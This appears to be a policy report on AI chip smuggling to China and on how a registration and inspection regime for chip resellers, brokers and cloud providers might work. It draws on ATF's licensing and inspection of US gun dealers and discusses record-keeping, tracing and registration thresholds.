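# Inspecting the AI chip trade: records, customer checks and risk-triggered audits of resellers, brokers and cloud providers

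## How AI chips reach their users and where they are diverted

AI chips are the processors developers use to train large AI models and run them for customers. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and most of those come from the American company Nvidia. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) puts Nvidia's share of the market at 80 to 95 percent. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the strongest AI chips to China and to other countries under a US arms embargo, on the grounds that the chips can be used for military and intelligence work. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules.

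AI chips still reach China in large numbers through diversion, in which a controlled item passes from lawful trade to a user, place or use that the rules forbid. Much of this happens after the manufacturer has sold the chips, among resellers, brokers and cloud providers. Whether a government can catch it by inspecting these firms depends on what each firm holds, knows and records.

### From the foundry to the cloud customer

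AI chips are usually traded in servers, metal boxes that typically hold eight GPUs each. Nvidia designs the GPUs but owns no chip factory. TSMC in Taiwan, a foundry that makes chips to other companies' designs, manufactures most of them. The foundry sells these chips only to Nvidia, and the paperwork consists of orders and shipping records between two large companies that know each other well.

Nvidia then sells the chips to a server builder such as Super Micro, Dell or Aivres. The builder mounts them on boards, adds memory, networking and cooling, and can link each GPU's serial number to the server's. Few firms later in the supply chain will have records this good. Nvidia knows the builder, and on large orders it often knows the final customer too, because the buyer, the builder and Nvidia negotiate together, according to Grunewald and Fist. On small orders, Nvidia may not know who the final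 customer is.

Some servers go straight from the builder to an AI lab or to a cloud provider, a firm that rents out the computing power of chips in its data centers. Others go to a distributor, a reseller appointed by the manufacturer, and then to a second or third reseller. A reseller may keep the servers in a warehouse for a few weeks, or it may never see them and have the builder ship them directly to its customer. Either way, it has invoices from its supplier and to its buyer, but no commercial reason to find out who gets the servers after that. A broker, who arranges the sale without owning the goods, has even fewer records, only some correspondence and a record of its commission.

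When a server crosses a border, the exporter declares the goods, their value and the recipient, the carrier issues a waybill, and the importer files a customs entry. These papers generally describe the type of goods but omit serial numbers, and they can take a different route from the goods. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in November 2026 that the vast majority of advanced chips booked as sales to Singapore never cross its borders, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Grunewald and Fist took Singapore's 18 percent share of Nvidia's 2024 revenue as a hint of diversion, given how few AI companies Southeast Asia has. Some of that share may well be diversion, but much of it presumably comes from chips that were only billed to Singapore.

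The server ends up in a data center, whose owner often does not own the server. In a colocation center, the operator provides space, power and cooling, and a tenant brings the hardware. The operator has a lease and an electricity meter but may know little about who uses the computing, as the analyst Royce Tan pointed out in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The tenant, often a cloud provider, holds the servers and knows its customers by their contracts, payments and log-ins. The cloud customer holds no hardware and may rent capacity only to sublet it.

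The government of the country where this happens can know less than any of the firms. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on December 1, 2026, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He had asked Washington for a list of the buyers.

### The basic terms of export control

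In export control, a license is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS enforces, can require a license for an export from the United States, a reexport from one foreign country to another, or a transfer between two parties inside a foreign country. So the rules can apply to a reseller in Kuala Lumpur even if it has never dealt with an American.

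Whether an AI chip export needs a license depends on its destination and recipient. The restricted countries are Macau and those in the EAR's Country Group D:5, the list of arms-embargoed countries that includes China. In October 2023 BIS began requiring a license for sales anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of its ownership chain) is headquartered in a restricted country. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explained that this was meant to keep firms from getting chips through foreign subsidiaries. The Singapore branch of a Beijing company, for example, is treated like the company itself. An independent Malaysian company could in practice buy freely until November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*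 (2026) extended the license requirement to Malaysia and four other countries with a high risk of diversion.

Chips that require an export license can still be exported legally if BIS grants one. Terms that BIS published in the Federal Register in January 2026 allow case-by-case licenses for exports to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200. Two of the conditions are that shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers receive, and that the recipient must screen out unauthorized remote users.

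An end-use check is a visit by US officials to a foreign buyer, either before BIS decides on a license (a pre-license check) or after the goods have shipped (a post-shipment verification). According to the International Trade Administration, the officials confirm that the buyer is genuine and reliable, and that it is using or passing on the goods as the rules allow. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) describes the checks as covering foreign end users in individual export transactions, so they are narrower than an audit of a dealer's whole business.

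### Physical and remote diversion

In physical diversion, the chip itself moves. Grunewald and Fist describe a case uncovered by the news site The Information, in which a company in eastern China wanted to buy about 2,400 H100s, then Nvidia's best GPU, for $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a Malaysian shell company with a website and an email address, and rented space in a local data center to house the GPUs temporarily. According to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, the order was big enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia. The space was rented so that there would be something to show the inspectors. Some weeks later, the GPUs were shipped to China. A reviewer with only the sales papers would have seen a local company, a delivery address and a working data center.

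Other methods are cruder. Sellers told reporters that they relabel shipments as tea or toys, and people in the trade described merchants in Malaysia, Japan and Indonesia sending servers to Hong Kong and then across the border to Shenzhen. Buyers can also get small numbers of restricted chips as part of much larger contracts. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips this way, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026.

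In remote diversion, the chip stays where it is and its owner rents the computing power to a user whom the rules bar from it. According to the National Law Review (2026), the rental trade grew after October 2023, when Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but it appeared that they could rent time on them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then regularly ranked among the top ten importers. Whether these rentals count as diversion depends on the law. Epoch AI still described them as generally permitted in April 2026, and the BIS rule of that November restricts them above a set volume. The trade is large. People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-center capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, although it is unclear how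 much of that capacity runs on controlled chips.

A company that buys AI chips can ship them to China or give Chinese customers remote access to them. The Wall Street Journal claims to have tracked 2,300 Nvidia chips, according to PC Gamer, in 32 server racks that went from Nvidia to Aivres. Inspur, a Chinese firm on the US trade blacklist, owns a third of Aivres's parent company. Aivres sold the racks for about $100 million to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat, which had already secured a customer in Shanghai. PC Gamer says in its headline that the chips made their way to China, but Indosat could have served that customer remotely without shipping them, and the invoices would look the same in both cases.

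The difference matters a great deal to an inspector. Counting serial numbers exposes a missing server. It does nothing about a rented one, because every chip is in its rack and the evidence is in the customer accounts. (Chinese companies have also designed their own chips and had foundries abroad make them. That route bypasses dealers, so inspecting dealers would not touch it.)

### The scale of smuggling

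Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, and the published figures come from models. Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated a median of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They modeled two routes. In the first, shell companies buy modest quantities from resellers in third countries, and vendors in China sell them on. In the second, a cloud provider acting as a front in South or Southeast Asia orders directly from chipmakers or server builders and sends part of the purchase to China. They set a range for each unknown and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from those ranges and records the spread of results.

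The reseller route has two main unknowns, the number of vendors and their average sales. Reporters had found around 70 vendors openly advertising banned GPUs, so the model allows for 38 to 150. It puts average sales per vendor at 17 to 1,000 chips a month. With 70 vendors, that gives about 14,000 to 840,000 chips a year, which helps explain why the final range is so wide. The two authors also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips or servers. The stock on offer implied around 100,000 H100s, though they warn that some listings are probably fake.

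Epoch AI covers a longer period and measures chips in a different unit, H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s with the same computing speed. It estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power. These estimates exclude remote use.

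The estimate combines two calculations. The first counts chips diverted from lawful trade. Epoch AI added up the chips alleged in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total because some allegations may be false or concern chips that never arrived, then scaled it up to account for undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. The second calculation estimates sales in China's gray market by multiplying the number of vendors by sales per vendor, much as the CNAS model does, and adds a share for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. Its median is 700,000.

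The estimate has two weak points. First, nearly nine-tenths of the 282,000 comes from two cases, the US prosecution over Super Micro servers and the reporting on Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia's catalog of Megaspeed's sites listed about 86,000. Megaspeed says it takes its duties under US export law extremely seriously. Courts had yet to test most of the allegations on the list when the estimate came out. Second, the detection rate is even less certain. Epoch AI assumes that between 10 and 80 percent of diversion has been detected, with a median of 25 percent, basing this on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Before any discount, a list of 282,000 would imply about 350,000 at the high detection rate and 2.8 million at the low one.

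A third estimate, by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk, falls between the others. The table gives medians as Epoch AI restates them, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

| | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | uses the CNAS figure | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | none | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
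| H100-equivalents, 2024–25 | none | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The agreement between these estimates is less reassuring than it looks, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI took its 2024 vendor numbers from the same source. Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Such gaps can have innocent causes, such as shipment through a third port. But at around $25,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion gap would equal some 130,000 H100s through one country, which is the same order of magnitude as the models' estimates.

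### No license to deal

BIS licenses transactions rather than dealers, so a firm can start reselling or brokering AI servers without needing permission to enter the business. A sale between two companies inside the United States is not an export and ordinarily needs no license. For exports, BIS relies largely on exporters to screen their buyers, and Grunewald and Fist argue that the law gives exporters a reason to know as little as possible, because criminal penalties require a willful violation. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) notes that BIS has published warning signs for resellers and distributors to look out for, but finds that enforcement gaps remain and calls for stronger verification duties on intermediaries.

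No other country appears to have introduced a dealer's license for AI chips either. Malaysia requires no license to import them, though since July 2025 it has required a permit for US chips to leave the country. When reporters asked about Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, the trade minister said he could not see which law to investigate it under if the company had bought GPUs for its own data centers, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The government plans to make data centers declare their controlled chips, but this duty would not cover the dealers who supply them. Singapore resellers now need a US license to resell affected chips, as The Business Times' *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls* explains, but this too is permission for a deal rather than a dealer's license. Some countries require brokers of strategic goods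 to register under general trade-control laws, but whether any of those laws covers brokers of AI servers would depend on its wording.

An inspection regime would first have to decide which resellers, brokers and cloud providers must register, so that inspectors know who is in the trade. Those firms would need to check buyers before each sale and keep records that let an outsider trace each chip by serial number from one owner to the next. Cloud providers would have to keep checking their customers, who change while the chips stay in place. Inspectors would then choose which firms to visit, compare their records with the chips in their racks and with their customer accounts, and respond to what they find with anything from a warning to a cutoff of further chips. Some organization would have to employ the inspectors, and many of the racks are in countries where US officials need the host country's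 consent to enter a building.

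## The model: how licensed gun dealers are inspected

The United States has had an inspection regime for the gun trade since 1968. Anyone in the business of making, importing or dealing in firearms needs a federal license, and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), part of the Justice Department, inspects the licensees. Like AI chips, guns are lawful for most buyers but not all. They often reach people barred from having them through a dealer who missed or ignored the warning signs. The regime also has a track record, which the Justice Department's auditors have reviewed several times, most recently in the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives' Risk-Based Inspection* (2023).

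### Getting a license

A would-be dealer applies to ATF, sends a copy of the application to the local police chief and has an in-person interview with ATF. Most dealers pay a $200 fee, according to The Smoking Gun, a news site run by the gun-control group Everytown. ATF's policy is to visit the premises before it decides. The investigator checks that the applicant has asked for the right type of license and that the applicant's "responsible persons", the people with authority over how the firm follows gun law, are able to comply. ATF must answer within 60 days and must issue the license if the applicant meets the requirements.

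ATF rarely denies a license. ATF's *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2025* lists 8,562 application inspections, of which 6,347 led to approval and 14 to denial. The other 2,201 applicants withdrew or gave up, some perhaps because they expected a denial. Even so, ATF has a named person and an address for every license, and the address is often a home. Single-family houses made up 39 percent of the premises that investigators inspected between 2016 and 2020, and storefronts 30 percent, according to ATF's *Industry Regulation*.

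The license runs for three years. At renewal, ATF searches the criminal records of the responsible persons but does not ordinarily revisit the premises. Since November 27, 2026, dealers have also had the option of running federal background checks on employees who handle guns (Parsons, *FBI Finalizes Rule for Gun Shop Employee Background Checks*, 2026).

### The dealer's records

The dealer's main record is the acquisition and disposition book, or bound book. When a gun arrives, the dealer enters its maker, model, serial number and supplier. When the gun leaves, the dealer closes the entry by adding the date and the recipient. Any gun with an open entry should still be in the building. Many dealers keep the book on a computer, and in 2026 ATF proposed formally authorizing electronic records.

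If the buyer has no license, the buyer and the dealer also fill in Form 4473, the firearms transaction record. The buyer gives a name and address and declares that they are not legally barred from having a gun. The dealer checks an identity document and contacts the National Instant Criminal Background Check System, which the FBI runs, to find out whether the buyer has a felony conviction or another disqualification. The dealer then records the result on the form, describes the gun, signs and keeps the form on file.

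The form also asks whether the buyer is the real purchaser. This question is aimed at straw purchases, in which someone with a clean record buys a gun for someone who could not pass the background check. Congress made straw purchasing a separate federal offense in 2022. A background check does not stop it, because the person at the counter is eligible. Shell companies cause the same problem in the chip trade.

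Someone who orders a gun online generally has to collect it from a dealer in person. ATF has proposed letting eligible buyers who live in the dealer's state prove their identity online and have the gun shipped to their home. ATF estimates that as many as half of all buyers might choose this, according to Mother Jones' *A new Trump administration rule could transform gun sales* (2026). ATF (2026) has also proposed simplifying the identity and residence checks on Form 4473. If both rules take effect, gun dealers will know many of their customers about as well as a chip reseller knows a company that orders by email.

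Most of this information stays with the dealer unless ATF asks for it, but dealers must report multiple sales and missing guns unprompted. A dealer who sells two or more handguns to the same buyer within five business days must report the sale to ATF, and a similar form covers certain rifles. A dealer who discovers that guns are missing has 48 hours to tell ATF and the local police. ATF can then send investigators to determine which guns are missing, and it made 495 such visits in the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2025.

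The multiple-sale report is a simple way to flag possible trafficking. Buying several pistols in a week is legal, and many people who do so are collectors, but a trafficker would also stock up this way. The system relies on dealers to file the reports, and inspectors cited 6,608 failures to do so in fiscal 2025.

### Tracing a gun

Suppose the police find a pistol at the scene of a shooting. They send its description and serial number to ATF's National Tracing Center. The center has no list of gun owners, so it asks the manufacturer where the pistol went. The manufacturer names a wholesaler, the wholesaler names a dealer, and the dealer finds the serial number in the book and pulls out the Form 4473 with the first buyer's name.

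If the dealer has closed, its records should already be at the center, because a licensee that goes out of business without a successor has 30 days to hand them over. The center held about 1.3 billion images of such records in June 2025, according to ATF's *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026). ATF keeps them in a form that staff cannot search by name, to comply with the ban on a gun registry. The center conducted 614,995 traces in fiscal 2024 and identified a purchaser in 464,325 of them, or about three-quarters.

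The trail normally ends with that purchaser, because federal law lets private owners sell guns without a background check or any record (Medical Xpress, 2009), although some states regulate these sales. The trail also breaks when a shop resells a used gun, because the manufacturer's records lead only to the dealer who sold it new.

ATF partly remedied this in 2000, when it began sending a notice called Demand Letter 2 to dealers whose guns often turned up at crime scenes within three years of sale. These dealers had to report the serial numbers of the used guns they acquired, so that the center could trace those guns to them. The Smoking Gun reports that ATF has now ended the program. A chip regime would face the same problem with second-hand servers, which leave their first owner after a few years and may pass through dealers unknown to the manufacturer.

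Dealers currently have to keep their books and forms until they close. In May 2026 ATF proposed letting them destroy most records after 20 or 30 years, and said it would destroy the records it holds from closed dealers on a similar schedule. ATF argues that old records are becoming less useful. The share of successful traces that relied on records up to 20 years old rose from 73 percent in fiscal 2014 to 89 percent in fiscal 2024.

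These percentages somewhat overstate the case for the proposal, because the number of successful traces more than doubled in that decade, while the number that needed older records fell only from 56,620 to 49,920. Parsons makes a similar objection in *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable* (2026), and adds that ATF never explains why the reasons it gave in 2022 for permanent records no longer hold. The question matters less for AI chips, because a 20-year-old chip will be useless for training a large model, whereas a pistol from 1990 still fires.

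### A routine inspection

ATF calls the routine visit a compliance inspection. Industry operations investigators carry it out; they are unarmed regulators who pass any signs of crime on to ATF's special agents. Before the visit, they run database checks, including a criminal record check on each responsible person. At the shop, they interview the people in charge, confirm who owns the business, look at its security and internal controls, and check that it follows state and local law.

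The investigators then count every gun in stock, which ATF requires at every compliance inspection; it does not accept a sample. They match each gun to its entry in the book by serial number, and they also look for a gun to match every open entry. If a gun has no entry, the dealer failed to record its arrival. If an open entry has no gun, the cause may be a theft, an unrecorded sale or a clerical error, and the dealer has to account for it. Counting the guns in a large warehouse can take a long time, and since 2015 ATF has had a Major Inspection Team to help with large stocks.

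The investigators also check the Forms 4473 for missing signatures, missing background checks and buyers who may be trafficking guns, such as someone who repeatedly buys the same cheap pistol. At the end, they go over the violations with the dealer, write down the dealer's response and explain the rules again, which ATF regards as one of the purposes of the visit. The dealer may face no consequences, a warning or, in a small number of cases, the loss of the license.

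In fiscal 2025, more than half of inspections (4,604 of 8,472) ended without a violation. The violations that investigators find are mostly paperwork failures. The most common, with 40,763 citations, was failing to keep an accurate, complete and timely acquisition and disposition book. Investigators also issued 31,006 citations for badly completed forms and 23,415 for failing to obtain a completed Form 4473.

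It is hard to tell from violation totals how much diversion is going on. One repeated mistake in a large firm's records counts as a violation every time, so a few inspections produce very large numbers. ATF's investigators cited 67.7 million violations between 2016 and 2020, but only about 2.4 million if the inspections that produced 50,000 or more citations each are excluded.

A clean inspection can be misleading too. If a dealer sells 20 pistols to a straw purchaser and records every one correctly, the count will match the records. An investigator could detect the sale only by noticing the pattern in the forms. The full count is good at catching theft and off-the-books sales, but much weaker at catching a buyer who lies.

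### How often ATF visits

The Firearms Owners' Protection Act of 1986 allows ATF one compliance inspection of a dealer every 12 months, with certain exceptions. The same act forbids any federal system for registering ordinary guns, their owners or their sales. ATF therefore has to visit dealers to check their books, because it has no central database to compare them with from its offices.

(The federal government does register a few types of weapon individually, such as machine guns, under a law of 1934. ATF processed 1.5 million forms under that law in fiscal 2025, covering 5.8 million weapons. In October 2026, after a court ruling, it stopped requiring registration of silencers and short-barreled guns, as the National Law Review's *ATF Stops Requiring Certain NFA Approvals and Registrations* explains. Dealers still have to record their sales of these items in the usual way.)

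The annual limit seldom matters, because ATF inspects far less often than it allows. ATF has aimed to inspect every licensee once every three years. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, it had 729 investigators and about 131,000 licensees in fiscal 2021, and made 6,660 compliance inspections. At that pace, inspecting every licensee once would take about 20 years.

The pace has improved since then, but staffing has not kept up. ATF had 857 investigators in fiscal 2024, according to Orchid Advisors' *2024 ATF FFL Inspection Violations*, and ATF reports that it made 9,696 compliance inspections that year. Both figures fell the following year.

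| Fiscal year | Investigators | Licensees | Compliance inspections | Years to visit every licensee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 729 | about 131,000 | 6,660 | 20 |
| 2024 | 857 | 128,960 | 9,696 | 13 |
| 2025 | 722 | 127,739 | 8,472 | 15 |

The last column makes ATF look worse than it is, partly because it includes collectors of old or unusual guns, whom ATF rarely inspects. There were 49,984 of them in fiscal 2025, and without them a full round of inspections would take about nine years. Fiscal 2021 was also unrepresentative because the pandemic kept investigators at home. In 2019, they inspected 14.5 percent of licensees other than collectors, equivalent to one visit every seven years. That is still less than half as often as ATF intended.

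ATF also spreads its inspections unevenly, which averages hide. The Inspector General's auditors looked at 76,164 active licensees and found 2,275 who had gone more than ten years without an inspection. Of the 55,239 who received their first license during the period under review, October 2010 to February 2022, only a third had received a compliance inspection by the end of it. Some of the others were newly licensed, but 745 had held a license since fiscal 2011 and had not been inspected since they qualified. By contrast, 15,361 licensees had two or more compliance inspections, with a median gap of 3.3 years, close to ATF's goal.

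The unevenness is partly deliberate, because ATF directs many visits to dealers it considers high-risk. Inspection rates also vary widely by state. In 2019 investigators inspected 35 percent of licensees in New Jersey and 30 percent in Texas, but only 2 percent in Wisconsin and 3 percent in Nevada.

ATF told the auditors that it lacks the resources to do more, and that growing gun sales have given its investigators more stock and records to check. The auditors had reported similar shortfalls in 2004 and 2013. Investigators also have other duties, some with legal deadlines. ATF must answer each applicant within 60 days, so in fiscal 2021 its investigators made 15,182 application inspections, more than twice the number of compliance inspections.

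The same investigators also inspect businesses that handle explosives. The law requires a visit to each of these at least once every three years, while for gun dealers three years is only a goal. ATF made 3,304 explosives inspections in fiscal 2025 for 8,955 licensees and permit holders, which is fast enough to meet the requirement. It helps that there are few such businesses, but the legal duty probably helps too, since a manager who is short of staff will put the compulsory visits first.

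The Trump administration has also changed how ATF responds to violations. In May 2025, ATF dropped its "zero-tolerance" policy, which presumed that a dealer would lose its license for certain violations, and told investigators to consider the circumstances of each case (ATF 2025). The inventory count, the review of forms and the records they rely on have stayed much the same.

### Do inspections reduce trafficking?

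The best-known evidence comes from comparing places with strict and lax oversight of dealers. In *Effects of State-Level Firearm Seller Accountability Policies on Firearm Trafficking*, Webster, Vernick and Bulzacchelli (2009) studied 54 US cities. They collected the state laws on gun sales and surveyed law enforcement agencies about what they did to make dealers comply. They built indicators of trafficking from ATF's traces of crime guns and used regression models to estimate how trafficking varied with the laws and enforcement.

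Cities with comprehensive regulation and oversight of dealers had significantly less trafficking of guns from within their own state. Everytown's *The Life-Saving Promise of State Gun Dealer Licensing* puts the difference at 64 percent. State regulation of private handgun sales was also associated with less trafficking. Laws that limited buyers to one handgun a month had no visible effect.

The study cannot show that inspections caused the 64 percent difference. "Comprehensive" oversight combines inspections with other rules, and the study cannot separate their effects. The cities also differed in many ways besides their treatment of dealers, and a difference that nobody measured could explain the result. In the same paper, laws that gave officials discretion to refuse a buyer a permit also seemed to reduce trafficking, but that association disappeared when the researchers accounted for how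 many people in each city owned guns.

Displacement is another worry. If a state watches its dealers closely, traffickers can buy guns in a neighboring state. In-state trafficking would then fall even if criminals had as many guns as before. Similarly, a crackdown on the chip trade in Malaysia could move it to Indonesia.

In *Evaluating the Effect of State Regulation of Federally Licensed Firearm Dealers* (2014), Irvin, Rhodes and colleagues studied homicide instead of trafficking. They examined four kinds of state rule between 1995 and 2010: dealer licensing, records of sales, inspections and compulsory reports of theft. Firearm homicide rates were lower in states that required licensing and inspections, and the researchers concluded that such rules "might be an effective harm reduction strategy". The study is only indirect evidence on whether inspections work, because it compares what state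 laws provided for. A state that inspected no dealers would count the same as one with the same law that inspected them all. States that pass one gun law also tend to pass others, which makes it hard to credit any one of them.

Giffords, a gun-control group, claims that homicide fell 36 percent in the "most successful" states that required dealer inspections. We can learn little from this about the other states that required them. If 20 states adopted a rule that had no effect, homicide would still fall sharply in a few of them for other reasons.

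A more direct test is to compare shootings near a shop before and after ATF finds violations there. *Licensed firearm dealers, ATF inspection violations, and the impact on local shootings* (2025) did this for inspections made between 2015 and 2017. It found a limited impact overall, although the pattern differed in economically disadvantaged communities. The result is disappointing for supporters of inspection, but not conclusive. Guns travel, so a dealer who stops selling to traffickers may reduce shootings in another city. The benefit may also come late, because trafficked guns typically take up to about three years to turn up in a crime, according to ProPublica, and the guns a careless dealer has already sold stay in circulation.

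There is better evidence that dealers' conduct matters. *Licensed firearm dealers, legal compliance, and local homicide*, a 2023 case study, found a higher risk of homicide near dealers with serious violations, such as selling to prohibited buyers. Giffords also describes a Milwaukee dealer whose sales policy apparently affected the whole city. After the dealer voluntarily stopped selling certain cheap handguns, the number of crime guns in the city that it had recently sold fell by 73 percent, and the flow of newly trafficked guns recovered there fell by 44 percent.

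It remains unclear how much inspections change a dealer's conduct. In *Impact of ATF Zero Tolerance Policy and Dealer Inspections on Firearm Homicide*, a blog post about a new study by Jiru and Worrall, Stevenson (2026) argues for more frequent inspections over harsher penalties, reasoning that a dealer who expects a visit every year will be more careful. That is plausible, but visits are now so rare that few dealers have had reason to expect one.

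### Guns and AI chips compared

ATF oversees nearly 78,000 licensees, not counting collectors. Nobody knows how many firms resell, broker or rent out AI chips, but there must be far fewer, which makes frequent inspection much more realistic. ATF's investigators averaged about 12 compliance inspections each in fiscal 2025, on top of their other work. If the chip trade consisted of 2,000 firms (an illustrative number), about 170 inspectors working at that rate could visit every firm once a year. However, inspecting a data center abroad would take longer than inspecting a gun shop in a private house.

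AI chips are also worth far more than guns. Many guns sell for a few hundred dollars, while a server with eight H100s costs at least $200,000. The chip trade could therefore bear the cost of much closer inspection, but smugglers can also afford much better deception than straw purchasers of guns can. The Chinese buyers of 2,400 H100s rented a data center in Malaysia to show to the inspectors.

Chips also differ from guns in how much harm one diverted item can do. A single pistol can kill someone, so ATF has good reason to insist on counting every gun. A military or an AI lab would need hundreds or thousands of chips and would gain very little from one, so chip inspectors could tolerate a few unexplained gaps and concentrate on the large holdings.

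The gun system depends on serial numbers. US law requires manufacturers and importers to mark each gun with one, and each licensee copies it into a record book, so the gun can be traced from the factory to its first buyer. AI chips are harder to trace after they leave the server builder, because resellers have no common record for passing the numbers on. An inspector would also have to look inside each server, because someone can remove the GPUs and leave the label on the case.

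Gun dealers are also easier for US regulators to reach. Every dealer that ATF inspects is in the United States and holds a US license it could lose. Many of the chip resellers and cloud providers that matter most are in Southeast Asia and have no such license. ATF's tracing center does help foreign police, but they contact it voluntarily because they want to solve a crime. A Chinese company with smuggled chips has no such reason to come forward.

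The biggest difference is that a diverted chip does not turn up at a crime scene, as a diverted gun often does. ATF received 654,879 trace requests in fiscal 2025, each of which gave it some information about where guns go after they leave the shop. ATF uses these traces to decide which dealers to inspect, and Webster and colleagues used them to measure trafficking. A smuggled chip sits out of sight in a data center, and nobody reports its serial number to the US government. Governments have to rely on online advertisements, seized shipments and the work of journalists, which mostly reveal careless smugglers.

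ATF's investigators count the guns in the shop and review the paperwork for those already sold, but they leave it to the police to find any that are diverted. A chip reseller that never handles the servers has no stock to count, so an inspector would have to take the serial numbers of the chips it has sold, go to the data center where they are supposed to be, and check that they are there.

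## Deciding who must register and what records they must keep

An inspector can trace a server from a reseller's books to a data center only if the inspector knows the reseller exists and the books include the server's serial number. In much of the chip trade, neither is true. The Straits Times reports that the Malaysian government has asked Washington for a list of Nvidia's customers so that it can enter them in a public registry and monitor whether they ship the equipment elsewhere. Anyone who sets up such a registry must first decide which firms it should cover and how many chips a firm can handle before it has to register.

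### Which firms to cover

Chipmakers are the easiest companies to register. Convergence Analysis, a research group that examined a possible US chip registry before the 2024 election, put the combined market share of Nvidia and AMD above 95 percent. By dealing with two or three companies, BIS could learn where nearly every high-end chip went first. But much of the diversion happens further down the supply chain.

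Distributors and resellers are the obvious next group to register, because their invoices link each supplier to the next buyer. But many are probably general computer dealers that sell an occasional AI server along with laptops and printers. Heavy registration and record-keeping duties might drive these firms out of the AI server trade, leaving it to fewer and larger dealers. That would make inspection easier but hurt the small firms and their customers.

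The rules should cover brokers, even though they own no stock to count. The Chinese company that wanted 2,400 H100s relied on a broker to set up its Malaysian shell company. If brokers were exempt, a reseller could also avoid the rules by having the server builder invoice the customer directly, taking a commission and calling itself a broker. The United States already requires brokers of military equipment to register with the State Department under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. A chip broker's records would be short, but they would show who asked for the servers and who paid the commission, which the builder may not know.

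Second-hand dealers matter less for the newest chips, because few of them have reached the used market. These dealers will matter more as cloud providers replace the servers they bought in 2023 and 2024. If the rules covered only new equipment, a smuggler could wait a few years and buy used servers, or pass new servers off as used.

In a colocation data center, the rules could cover the operator, the tenant or both. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule on remote access covers anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, including an operator that had no part in importing it. A registry could similarly require both companies to file. The tenant would list its servers, and the operator would list its tenants and each one's electricity use. An eight-GPU H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts,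 so 40 of them would draw up to about 400 kilowatts. A tenant that declares 40 servers but uses two megawatts would need to explain the difference.

The rules should define all these firms by what they do. They should cover any company that sells AI servers or is paid to arrange a sale, whether it calls itself a distributor, a consultant or a logistics firm.

### Where to set the threshold

The EAR measures a chip's computing power in total processing performance (TPP). In a multiply-accumulate operation, a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The chip's TPP is twice its peak rate of these operations, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. The aggregate TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual TPPs.

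The November rule requires a license when a foreign data center gives companies from restricted countries access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The table shows how much hardware that is, using figures from the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 GPU | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 GPU | 36,000 | 334 |
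| B300 GPU | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300 GPUs | 3,888,000 | 4 |

A threshold in total processing performance (TPP) represents the same amount of computing power even as chips improve. A limit of 758 chips, by contrast, would let a dealer handle 3.4 times as much computing power in B300s as in H100s.

Regulators have chosen different thresholds. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025 and BIS never enforced, would have let each customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a license. The White House described that as roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs. WilmerHale calls the new threshold of 12 million TPP "notably low".

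Even a threshold of 12 million TPP would be too high for deciding which dealers must register. In Grunewald and Fist's model of smuggling, the smallest vendors in China sell an average of 17 chips a month. An overseas dealer could supply one of them with 204 H100s a year, or about 3.2 million TPP. Buyers can also split their orders. Four shell companies that each bought 600 H100s could together acquire the 2,400 that the Chinese company wanted, and each would stay below 12 million TPP.

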